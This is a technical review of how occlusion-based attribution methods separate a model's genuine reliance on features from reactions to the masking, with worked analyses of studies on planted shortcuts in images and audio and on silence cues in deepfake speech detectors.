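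All of these answers are right, given what is visible. But MCal receives only the outputs, and two-thirds of the scans with the output "healthy" had a clean prediction of "tumour". The loss is therefore lowest when the corrected probability of a tumour is 0.67. Covering a tumour lowered the output from 1 to 0 before the correction, but lowers it only from 1 to 0.67 afterwards, if the clean scan has its own map. The score therefore misses two-thirds of the model's genuine reliance on the tumour. The KL measure nevertheless improves from 0.38 to 0.22, because the corrected model now predicts "tumour" for every altered scan.

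So the correction can hide reliance, but only to a limited extent. MCal never receives the scan, so it can't use new clues in it, as a retrained model can, or distinguish a hidden tumour from a healthy brain. For a two-class model with a single output score, a correction with a positive slope also preserves the order of the altered outputs for any given share of missing features. Simple occlusion with parts of equal size would then rank the parts as before, and only the sizes of the scores would change. With more classes, W mixes their logits, so the ranking can change too.

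The published tests can't show how much of the change in scores comes from the correction hiding the model's reliance on features. Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model have better sufficiency after correction, meaning that the top features alone preserve more of the model's confidence. This is expected because the loss trains the map to preserve the clean answer on partial inputs. They also report lower "sensitivity" and regard it as a gain in robustness, but sensitivity is another name for comprehensiveness, which should be high for a good explanation. The lower value could mean that MCal removed a reaction to black patches or that it hid the model's dependence on the top features.

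After correction, LIME also gives less weight to patches at the border of the brain scans, where a tumour is unlikely to be. We would expect this if the border scores came from the model's reaction to the patches, but also if the model had relied on a scanner's mark in the corner and the correction had shrunk that mark's score. An auditor who uses MCal should therefore keep the uncorrected scores as well.

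## Does occlusion find dependencies that the auditor does not already suspect?

An auditor who suspects that a tumour detector uses a scanner's mark could find out by running the model on the same scans with and without the mark, and would hardly need an attribution. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, note that people use attributions because they can't anticipate every such artefact.

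Finding an unsuspected cue is harder than confirming a suspected one, because the attribution has to mark the cue on the images the auditor happens to inspect, and the auditor has to realise what the mark means. Showing that a model uses no shortcut is harder still. The auditor needs reason to think that the method would have found a shortcut if there were one, and that it doesn't mark cues the model ignores.

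### Shortcuts with a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a natural dataset, so a researcher can't tell what an attribution has missed. Researchers usually get around this by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a watermark to one class of training pictures, train a model and check whether its attributions highlight the watermark. But the model may not use the planted shortcut. If it relies on the animal in the picture instead, an attribution that doesn't highlight the watermark is correct. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier benchmark, where a model could do well using either the animal or the planted background.

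They avoided it by scrambling the labels of bird photographs. Each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, so a model that uses only the birds has

expected accuracy ≤ max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the birds do not help a model predict the class. The researchers then altered every picture in one class by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing its brightness or hue. A model that reaches 95% accuracy must get nearly all of it from the altered region, so nearly all of the attribution should fall there.

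Two of the five tested methods, LIME and SHAP, mask parts of the picture. SHAP did best of the five, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution in the altered region. A random map would have put 40% there, because the region covered 40% of the picture. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although auditors need more help with small ones. Absent cues were also a problem. LIME can hide a watermark but can't add one, so it can't easily show that a model chose the other class because the watermark was missing.

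### The challenge to attribution audits

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted three cues in images: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. Each cue predicted a single class, such as "pre-puberty" in the hand X-rays.

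They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had put in a class other than the linked one, then measured what share switched to the linked class. If more than 85% switched, they counted the model as relying on the shortcut. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

They then compared pairs of attribution maps using an index of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over four attribution methods when the cue was the tag. The false-alarm measure has two versions.

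| Measure | Maps compared | Good result | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut model on tagged images; the tag alone | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut and normal models on untagged images | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm | Shortcut and normal models on tagged images | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
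| False alarm against the tag | Normal model on tagged images; the tag alone | Low | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The methods could therefore confirm that a model relied on a visible tag when the auditor already suspected it. They performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it explicitly. They also raised false alarms, because the maps of normal models marked the tag too. On the dog photographs, one method's maps resembled the tag slightly more for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71).

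Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag, but the evidence for this is weaker. For three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern measure was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by their own rule, so the two models' maps differed on untagged images. An auditor would still struggle to use this difference, because they would have no normal copy of the model for comparison and no tag in the image to notice. But by using this measure, Adebayo and colleagues assume that the auditor sees only untagged images. If the tag appears on most images in one class, anyone who browses that class will come across it.

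All four attribution methods tested rely on gradients rather than occlusion, although one of them, integrated gradients, starts from a black image. The study challenges attribution audits in general, but it doesn't measure how well occlusion would have done. We expect that occlusion would also have trouble revealing that the model uses the blur. Covering a blurred background with grey might show that the model uses the background, but not that it uses the blur, and a blurred fill would hardly change the image.

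The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw attributions, the training images with the most influence, or scores from TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies. Without a warning about shortcuts, the median rating of the shortcut model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations, so people who saw explanations were more doubtful but did not reject the model. With a warning, its median rating was 2 only among people who saw TCAV scores. Among those who saw attributions, the median was 3 for the shortcut model and 4 for the normal model. Among those who saw influential training images, it was 3 for both models.

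Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that attributions contain information about shortcuts that people can't see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from one integrated-gradients map whether a model had the shortcut. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new models, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time for one dataset and about 99–100% for the other. In the second dataset, it succeeded even on images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes.

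The classifier was trained on 140 models whose status the researchers knew, and all the shortcut models used the same cue. Its success shows that the information is there, but an auditor who has only one model and doesn't know the cue couldn't train such a classifier. Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three measures. In a toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 to 0.996 on them, while ideal maps scored 0.990 to 1.000.

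### Cues that stand out but were never learned

False alarms are still a problem for gradient methods. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on no pictures. The first group learned to rely on the watermark, as their score for separating the classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it no longer predicted the animal.

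All five attribution methods gave pixels in the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in every group of networks. Among networks trained on watermarks, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 61–70% of the variation in the watermark's importance, while whether the watermark had predicted the class explained only 2–3%. The watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

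Clark and colleagues attribute this to salience, meaning that the methods favour bright or sharp-edged areas. That explains much of it, but the watermark also affected the networks trained without it, whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had a watermark. These networks had not learned the watermark as a shortcut, but an attribution that gives it some weight isn't entirely wrong about how they respond to it.

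Occlusion measures changes in the model's output, so it can't flag an area just because it is bright. It can still flag an area wrongly if the fill itself changes the output, or if covering a watermark also covers part of the animal underneath.

### Locating the sound behind an answer

Audio offers a more direct test of occlusion, because people can annotate when a sound occurs. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, used these annotations as the answer key for five tasks:

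- detecting the word "little" in read speech
- detecting speech, music or dogs in AudioSet clips with the transformer AST, which makes three tasks
- counting the kick drums in a sequence of ten drum hits.

They divided each clip into 100-millisecond segments and made 3,000 masked copies, each with 20–40% of the clip replaced by zeros or Gaussian noise. As in LIME, they then fitted a simpler model to the outputs to score each segment. They tried a linear model, a version of SHAP, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

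They graded each explanation by its AUC, the chance that a random segment inside the event scores higher than a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. For the word "little", every method came close to 1. The random forest was best in all five tasks, probably because the effect of masking one segment depends on which others are masked.

Noise was the better fill for the drum task, and zeros were better for all three AudioSet tasks. Since the AudioSet tasks share one model, Bolaños and colleagues suggest that the best fill may depend on the model. But the drum task used different sounds as well as a different model, so the sounds could also explain the difference. The researchers also found that SHAP did much worse when its scores had to start from the model's output for a fully masked clip, as is usual, so they dropped that requirement. This fits the evidence that classifiers treat a fully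 masked clip as a sound of its own.

The annotations are an imperfect answer key. A kick drum is loud at first and then fades, so the later part of the annotated event may not matter to the model. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second, the best AUC for drums rose to nearly 1 and the methods ranked in the same order. Scoring against the annotations also treats everything outside the event as irrelevant. That is doubtful for AST, which kept about half its usual score when Li and colleagues blanked the labelled sound. An explanation that correctly marked the context would score lower.

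Even so, comparison with the key revealed a problem with the usual faithfulness score, a form of deletion test. For the drums, this score ranked SHAP first, but SHAP came last when the methods were compared with the event locations. *AttributionLab* (2023) found a similar mismatch in a synthetic image task where the correct attribution was known by design. Measured against that attribution, LIME came first of eight methods and simple occlusion came sixth, but the insertion test ranked occlusion second. Across the eight methods, the insertion test's ranking had a correlation of 0.02 with the correct ranking, and the deletion test's had a correlation of 0.47.

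### A cough in happy speech

Bolaños and colleagues then planted a shortcut in a dataset of acted emotional speech by adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording. The model's AUC for recognising "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which suggests that it had learned to use the coughs. The random forest with zero fill located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

They conclude that such explanations would expose the problem to someone who didn't know of it. This is plausible, because a person who listened to the highest-scored parts of several happy recordings would keep hearing coughs. But the AUC measures how well the explanations locate coughs whose positions are already known, and nobody tested whether uninformed listeners would notice the problem.

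The comparison with a model trained on the original recordings is less reassuring. In the one example Bolaños and colleagues show, this model gave the most weight to the word "great" and some to phrases such as "fully approve", but also some to the added cough. They think the cough affected the output a little because the training data probably contained very few coughs.

If the audit is meant to find out whether the model learned to treat coughs as a sign of happiness, the cough's score is a false alarm. The score may still correctly reflect that an unfamiliar sound disturbed the model, because the cough is what makes the original input strange, and silencing it removes the strangeness. But a reaction to the silent gap would produce the same kind of score. So would the loss of speech, because the researchers laid the cough over the recording, and silencing it also silences any words underneath.

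The scoring method adds to the uncertainty. A random forest's importance scores have no sign, so they don't show whether the cough made "happy" more or less likely. They are also shares of a total, so some part of every clip ranks as most important even if masking hardly changes the output. An auditor therefore can't rule out a shortcut from the curve alone. Adding the same cough to sad and angry recordings would be more informative, because a model with the shortcut should shift towards "happy", and there is no particular reason to expect that shift in a model that is merely disturbed.

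The 0.92 shows that the method finds a strong shortcut. But the study doesn't report how often the clean model's scores peaked at the cough, so we can't tell how often the method would suggest a shortcut that doesn't exist.

### From single clips to recurring concepts

A cue that looks accidental in one clip may be recognizable as a pattern across thirty. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) observes that most attribution audits still examine images one at a time, without statistical tests over the whole dataset. Some newer methods look for patterns across images but start from what the auditor already suspects. For example, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) works from sensitive attributes that the auditor already knows.

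*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that does not require the auditor to suspect a dependency beforehand. The method scores the segments of each clip with the random forest and zero fill, keeps the top tenth and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining audio. A text model condenses each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts that distinguish that class from the others. The method keeps a concept if it was found for at least three of the six models.

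To test it, they chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in AudioSet. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the second sound and another on target clips that didn't. They judged that a classifier had learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse on test clips without the second sound. The table covers the classifiers trained on clips with the second sound. Recall is the average of the recall on target clips and the recall on all other clips.

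| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Concept pointing to the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" (5 of 6) |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

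Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the method clearly named three of the cues but described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". One of the six audio models identified it as wind, but the method discarded that answer because it requires three models to agree. This requirement reduces invented descriptions but also removes some correct ones. The wind shortcut may also have been weaker than it appears in the table. The classifier trained without wind did better on the windy bird clips too (0.845 against 0.762), so those clips were probably easier, which would account for nearly half of the drop.

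This is the best evidence here that occlusion can lead an auditor to an unsuspected cue, since nobody specified laughter or speech in advance. But the test was small, and the cues were common in their class and easy to name.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes report no false alarms, but their criterion is lenient. A classifier without a shortcut passes if the concepts include its target sound, whatever else they include. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the concepts also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and more of the audio models agreed on "beep" than on "applause". The researchers trace the beeps to music that the masking had cut into short pieces, and the explosions to the noise of the applause itself. An auditor who didn't know whether the classifier had a shortcut would have to investigate all of these concepts.

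They see the crowd noise and music as shortcuts that the method found by itself. That may be true of the crowd noise, which fits the tags on 21 of the 30 applause clips, but they didn't test whether removing it changes the classifier's performance. The silent fill at least partly produced the "beep", and here it misled the models describing the sound rather than the classifier.

The method didn't list "laughter" among the other applause classifier's concepts, but that classifier's clips probably contained no laughter, so this is weak evidence of accuracy. The dog clips are a better control because they contained clocks that the classifier had not learned to use, and the method didn't list clocks. However, this is only one pair, and the audio models might have missed a quiet clock, just as most of them missed the wind.

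### Dropping tokens across ImageNet

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* looks for unsuspected cues in images by comparing what lies inside and outside the object's bounding box. The method drops each of a picture's 196 tokens in turn and records the fall in the probability of the correct class, which it calls the token's influence. It then calculates two ratios:

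average index = mean influence outside the box / mean influence inside the box

maximum index = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box

A value above 1 means that the tokens outside the box mattered more. The researchers applied the method to nearly 39,000 ImageNet images, after leaving out 11,221 whose boxes covered almost the whole image. They compared three transformers that shared a design but were trained differently. On images that all three classified correctly, the mean maximum index was 0.35 for DINO, which first learned from unlabelled images, and 0.64 for the model trained only with labels. In some images the most influential tokens lay on a watermark, a cue that nobody had specified in advance.

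Many other high values have less to do with shortcuts. "Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest maximum index for all three models. The researchers inspected several hundred pictures and found genuine cues outside the object, such as the players in sports photographs, but also boxes that covered only part of the object, and near-identical classes. Pictures labelled "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" can look almost the same, so it makes sense for a model to use the rest of the keyboard.

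Small objects also raise the maximum index for a statistical reason. Suppose influence were random and had the same spread for every token. If the box contained 20 of the 196 tokens, the largest value would fall outside it with probability 176/196, or 90%, and the index would then exceed 1. The researchers regard the maximum index as more effective for small objects, but part of the increase may come from there being more tokens outside the box than inside it.

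They compared the two indices with a test that adds noise inside or outside the object, using 4,375 pictures from 20 classes. Each index agreed with the noise test on whether a picture showed a shortcut for 59.5–79.5% of the pictures, depending on the model and index. These figures are hard to interpret without the rate expected by chance. If the index and the noise test each flagged a random fifth of the pictures, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't validated the indices against known shortcuts.

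They also applied the method to mammograms, where the influential tokens sometimes lay outside the breast area, for example on chest fat. A radiologist would want to follow this up, but the examples don't show that the models' accuracy depends on those tokens.

A model with a low index may still rely on a shortcut. Dropping one token leaves most of a large watermark in place, and, as with the two dogs, what remains may be enough to keep the answer unchanged. A shortcut inside the box, such as a tag on the object itself, would even lower the index. A developer can also hide a dependency from this kind of audit by building a model that behaves differently on masked inputs.

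## Do detectors of fake speech rely on silence?

Researchers already know of one shortcut in the training data for detectors of fake speech, so they can compare masking results with it. These detectors judge whether a recording contains a human voice or speech made by software, which may read out a text (text-to-speech) or make one speaker sound like another (voice conversion). *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) reports that every detector labels some genuine recordings as fake, so a developer has to balance this error against labeling fake recordings as genuine.

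A detector gives each recording a score and flags it as fake if the score is above a threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of fakes that pass as genuine, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine recordings flagged as fake. Raising the threshold increases false acceptances and reduces false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is 0% for a perfect detector and 50% for random guessing.

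The shortcut is in ASVspoof 2019, a widely used dataset of genuine and fake speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that its genuine recordings had much longer silences at their ends, because text-to-speech systems usually produce none. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, found that the median silence at the start of a test recording was 0.77 seconds for genuine speech and 0.05 seconds for fakes. A small network given only the length of this opening silence reached an EER of 15.1%. Müller and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on whole recordings, and its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when they trimmed the ends of the test recordings.

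*The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the length of a silence from its content. The length is an accident of how the dataset was made, but the content, such as faint background noise, can be a legitimate clue because software may imitate it badly. Together, the two are highly informative. A convolutional network called SENet, trained and tested on recordings with all the speech masked and only the silences left, still reached an equal error rate (EER) of 6.24%, compared with 1.14% on whole recordings.

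### Filling pauses with genuine silence

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) studied three detectors: AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS. All three start with WavLM, a pretrained speech model that turns each frame of about 20 milliseconds into lists of numbers. The researchers computed integrated gradients for 100 recordings and annotated the parts with the highest scores. They concluded that AASIST bases its decisions mainly on the background and the stretches without speech, and often treats unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake.

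To check this, they overwrote every non-speech frame in the test set:

masked frame = 0.1 × original frame + 0.9 × average frame of genuine silence

A second test replaced the loudest speech sounds with the average of the nearest unmasked frames. The table gives the EER after each edit, and the two error rates at the threshold that gave the original EER.

| Detector | Edit | EER | False acceptance | False rejection |
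|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | None | 4.06% | 4.06% | 4.06% |
| AASIST | Silence | 5.08% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| AASIST | Loud speech | 17.81% | 22.41% | 8.73% |
| SLS | None | 3.98% | 3.98% | 3.98% |
| SLS | Silence | 4.54% | 47.01% | 0.90% |
| SLS | Loud speech | 4.03% | 5.64% | 3.20% |
| CA-MHFA | None | 5.26% | 5.26% | 5.26% |
| CA-MHFA | Silence | 5.32% | 5.50% | 5.19% |
| CA-MHFA | Loud speech | 5.17% | 5.12% | 5.20% |

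AASIST accepted almost every fake after the silence edit, yet its EER rose by only about one point. This can happen if the edit shifts all the scores together. Suppose two fakes score 3 and 5, two genuine recordings score −5 and −3, and the detector rejects recordings that score above 0. If the edit lowers every score by 10, both fakes pass, so the false acceptance rate goes from 0% to 100%. A new threshold of −10 would still separate the two groups perfectly, so the EER stays at 0%.

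Staněk and colleagues call the effect on AASIST catastrophic and take it as confirmation that the detector evaluates background noise. The effect would be catastrophic for a company that kept the old threshold, but AASIST could still rank most fakes above most genuine recordings, even though the edit gave all recordings nearly the same silence. AASIST therefore seems able to tell the two apart without the content of the pauses. Some of that content may have survived, however, because each masked frame kept a tenth of its original value and WavLM mixes information between neighbouring frames.

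The shift has two plausible explanations. AASIST may treat natural silence as evidence of a human speaker, in which case the fill added that evidence to every fake. This would be reliance, revealed by adding a cue rather than removing one. Alternatively, AASIST may react to the almost uniform pauses, which are unnatural because real background noise varies from frame to frame. Staněk and colleagues chose the fill to avoid unnatural inputs, but an average of many silences may not resemble any of them. Testing a fill averaged from fake recordings would have helped distinguish the two explanations. If AASIST relies on the difference between genuine and fake silence, that fill should make recordings look less genuine than the first one did, while a reaction to uniformity should be about the same for both.

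This test also doesn't address the 2019 shortcut, because Staněk and colleagues used a later dataset, ASVspoof 5. Its organisers had removed the silence at the ends of the test recordings (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). The edit therefore mostly affected pauses within the speech, and it changed their content but not their length.

Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of silence, using older detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. They added non-speech to both ends of the fake recordings and left the genuine ones unchanged. The AASIST detector in this table takes the raw sound wave as input and does not use WavLM.

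| Added to the fakes | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.14% | 6.76% | 1.59% |
| Silence from genuine recordings | 23.05% | 25.37% | 15.88% |
| White noise | 2.90% | 9.30% | 12.59% |
| Silence from fake recordings | 2.65% | 5.14% | 10.13% |

For SENet, only genuine silence raised the EER much, so the content of the silence mattered far more than its presence. For AASIST, silence from fakes raised the EER 60% as much as genuine silence did. This effect may reflect reliance on the length of the silence, but AASIST takes only four seconds of sound, so the added silence may also have displaced some of the speech. Detectors trained on the same data can thus respond to different properties of silence, and testing only one kind of fill would not have revealed this.

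### Smoothing the loudest speech

The edit to loud speech raised AASIST's EER by almost 14 points, far more than the edit to silence did. Interpreted like the silence result, this increase would mean that AASIST relies heavily on loud speech. Staněk and colleagues instead say that AASIST flags the artificial edit as "a massive spoofing artifact". They therefore attribute the silence result to reliance and the loud-speech result to a reaction to the edit, without a test that separates the two.

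The direction of the errors doesn't fit their explanation well. If AASIST had treated the edit as a sign of a fake, it should have accepted fewer fakes, but false acceptance rose from 4.06% to 22.41%. False rejection also rose, though by less. The rise in both suggests that the edit removed or scrambled information that AASIST uses, which would mean it relies on loud speech more than the annotations imply.

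The result for CA-MHFA also seems to conflict with Staněk and colleagues' description of it as a detector of flaws in individual speech sounds, since smoothing the loudest sounds slightly improved its EER. They suggest that it relied instead on consonants and word boundaries that the edit left in place. This is possible, since CA-MHFA is particularly sensitive to sounds such as "s", which aren't necessarily among the loudest.

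### Adding four seconds of silence

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested the 2019 shortcut by lengthening the silence at the start or end of recordings with four seconds of zeros or white noise. They compared detectors given standard training, which included artificial distortions, with detectors trained the same way but with silence randomly trimmed. All the detectors used XLS-R, another pretrained speech model.

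They measured the damage with a cost that combines the two error rates at a fixed threshold. With the standard ASVspoof settings, which Wang and colleagues explain, it is

cost = 1.9 × false rejection rate + false acceptance rate

The factor of 1.9 comes from assuming that genuine recordings are 19 times as common as fakes and that accepting a fake counts ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. Rubio and colleagues report each change relative to the original cost, so +63.73 means the cost rose by 63.73 times its original value.

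The next table shows the effect of adding zeros to the start of the fakes only. The genuine recordings and the threshold stay the same, so the whole change in cost comes from false acceptance. We calculated the last two columns from the published figures.

| Training | Original cost | Relative change | New cost | Change in share of fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2019 data | 0.004 | +63.73 | 0.26 | +25 points |
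| Standard, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | +15.60 | 0.10 | +9 points |
| With trimming, 2019 data | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 | +10 points |
| With trimming, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 | −6 points |

For the detectors trained on 2019 data, the relative changes in cost differ by a factor of 130, but the changes in the share of fakes accepted differ by a factor of only about 2.6. The relative change makes the standard detector look extremely fragile because its original cost was close to zero. Even on the lengthened fakes, the standard detector had a slightly lower cost than the detector trained with trimming.

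The conversion also weakens two of the paper's conclusions. Adding ASVspoof 5 data reduced the effect of the zeros about as much as trimming did and left the original cost very low, although Rubio and colleagues say that extra data doesn't solve the problem if it contains the same shortcut. They also call the detectors trained with trimming "fully decoupled" from the shortcut, partly because the cost hardly changed when they lengthened both classes. For the detector trained on 2019 data, the cost fell by about 0.02, a relative change of −0.11. Lengthening only the fakes had raised the cost by 0.10, so lengthening the genuine recordings must have lowered it by 0.12, which means about six points fewer false rejections. The zeros made both classes look more genuine to this detector, and the two effects on the cost roughly cancelled out.

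This direction is the experiment's best evidence for reliance, because detectors trained on the 2019 data learn that long silences go with genuine speech. White noise had almost the same effect as zeros on the standard detector trained on 2019 data (+65.95), so digital silence itself isn't the cause. But four seconds is five times the median opening silence of genuine recordings, and Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that this is much longer than the silences in training. A detector's response to such a long silence may not show how it uses ordinary ones.

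The added silence may also have pushed out the speech. The detectors take 64,600 samples, or about 4.04 seconds, and four seconds of zeros fill 64,000 of them. If the software adds the zeros at the start and then keeps the first 64,600 samples, only 0.04 seconds of the recording remain. Fakes could then pass simply because the evidence against them is missing. If the software crops the recording first, the speech remains, but the input may be twice as long as those in training. Rubio and colleagues don't specify the order. Zeros at the end of the fakes hurt detection less (+43.73), which fits adding the zeros before cropping, since a long recording would fill all 64,600 samples before the zeros began. It would also fit a detector that mainly uses the start of a recording.

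Padding can change how a model represents the speech that remains. Elabid and Arar found that adding zeros to fill a four-second window changed WavLM's features for the original sound by an average of 31% of their size at layer 4. This happens because one step normalises each feature over the whole input, including the zeros. Masking the padding in the later layers reduced the change to 15%. They didn't test XLS-R, which may not have this problem.

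Besides trimming, the training for the second group of detectors also included echoes, background noise, phone-line compression and recordings with masked stretches of time. Training on masked stretches could make a detector less likely to react to a long blank, even if it still relied on ordinary silences. Both explanations therefore predict the smaller effect of the zeros.

### Codecs as a control

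Rubio and colleagues used codecs, which compress speech for transmission, as a control for general fragility. In their test data, codecs affect genuine and fake recordings alike, so the harm they do should reflect unfamiliar sound rather than a shortcut. Codecs raised the cost by similar proportions in two detectors trained on 2019 data, the standard one (+0.81) and the one trained with trimming (+0.68). Because the zeros affected the two detectors so differently, Rubio and colleagues conclude that the effect of silence is not just a response to unfamiliar sound.

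The idea is good, but the comparison mixes two datasets. The codec results come from ASVspoof 2021, where adding zeros to the start of the fakes produced relative changes in cost of +0.57 and +0.29, far smaller than on the 2019 data. Rubio and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on the standard detector to the genuine recordings in the 2021 data, which have less silence at their ends. However, that detector's original cost was 0.302 on the 2021 data, so a relative change of +0.57 is a rise of 0.17, not much less than the rise of 0.25 on the 2019 data. The larger original cost explains most of the fall in relative change from +63.73 to +0.57.

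The control is imperfect for two other reasons. The detector trained with trimming was also trained on similar codecs, while the standard one was not. And a codec alters the whole recording slightly, unlike a four-second blank, so two detectors could perform equally well on codecs and still react differently to the blank.

### Trimming without a fill

Elabid and Arar's main experiment avoids fills altogether. They left WavLM unchanged, trained a small classifier on each of its 12 layers, and used ASVspoof 2019 recordings either whole or with the silence at the ends trimmed. They then tested each classifier on both kinds of recording. These are the EERs for one version of the classifier at layer 4:

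| Training recordings | Tested on whole recordings | Tested on trimmed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

For classifiers trained on whole recordings, trimming only the test recordings raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 points, depending on the layer and on how the classifier summarised the recording. This is stronger evidence of reliance than the masking results, because trimming adds nothing to the recording and speech without silence at its ends is common in the training data, where it is usually fake. A classifier that labels a trimmed genuine recording as fake is therefore applying a rule that works on its ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that AASIST trained on unaltered recordings tended to classify speech without silence as fake.

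Unfamiliarity alone seems to do little harm here. The classifier trained on trimmed recordings had a slightly lower EER on whole recordings, which were unfamiliar to it, than on trimmed ones (5.37% against 5.99%).

Training on trimmed recordings removed only part of the increase in error. At layer 4, the EER rose by 6.27 points when only the test recordings were trimmed and by 4.51 points when the training recordings were trimmed too. About 72% of the rise remained, compared with 41% at layer 12. These shares show that the silences contained information that the retrained classifier could not fully replace, but, as with other retraining tests, they don't measure what the original classifier relied on.

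The loss also depended on the type of fake. When both the training and test audio were trimmed, the EER for one text-to-speech system, A10, rose by 17 to 24 points across the six classifier versions that Elabid and Arar compared. For A17, a voice-conversion system, the EER fell by about one point. This difference fits the origin of the shortcut, because voice conversion starts from a human recording and largely keeps its silences.

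Results on another dataset suggest that this reliance is limited in practice. In-the-Wild contains real and fake recordings of public figures, and there the fakes have longer opening silences (a median of 0.24 seconds, against zero for genuine speech). If silence strongly influenced the classifiers trained on whole recordings, trimming should have removed a misleading cue and noticeably lowered their error. At the main trimming threshold, it changed the EER by at most 1.11 points at any layer. However, trimming removed little audio from these recordings, so the test is fairly weak. When the training recordings were trimmed as well, the EER at layer 4 fell from 18.26% to 15.08%, but the 95% interval for that improvement just includes zero.

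It is well established that detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 rely on silence at the ends of recordings. The evidence comes mainly from measuring the data and trimming recordings, not from the more dramatic figures of 99.99% and +63.73. On ASVspoof 5, the silence edit shows that AASIST's scores are highly sensitive to what fills the pauses. It remains unresolved whether AASIST uses those pauses to tell actual fakes from genuine speech.

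## How can an auditor separate reliance from reaction in a given model?

To separate reliance from reaction, an auditor can change one thing at a time and compare the results, because a single occlusion score can't distinguish the two. Six checks are useful, and it makes sense to run the easiest first. Four need only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs: running the fully masked input, adding matched controls, varying the fill, and changing the suspected cue to another natural value. The other two, planting a known cue and repeating the audit across training seeds, require training new copies of the model, which an outside auditor can seldom do.

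### The fully masked input

The auditor first covers the entire input with the fill and records the output being audited. This shows which way the fill alone pushes that output.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three of the systems never answered "yes" when asked whether a disease sign was present. A fourth, a simple classifier built on an image model called RAD-DINO, answered "yes" for 77% of the noise images and 84% of the cats. If a mask that covers nothing important has a similar effect on an X-ray that does show disease, it will push the first three systems toward an incorrect "no" and the fourth toward a correct "yes".

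An auditor can't use the check to predict how a model will react to a small patch next to real content. Some models also refuse to answer. Gemma-4-26B refused for most of the cat photographs, usually with the explanation that "there is no chest", so the auditor has to decide in advance whether a refusal counts as a changed answer.

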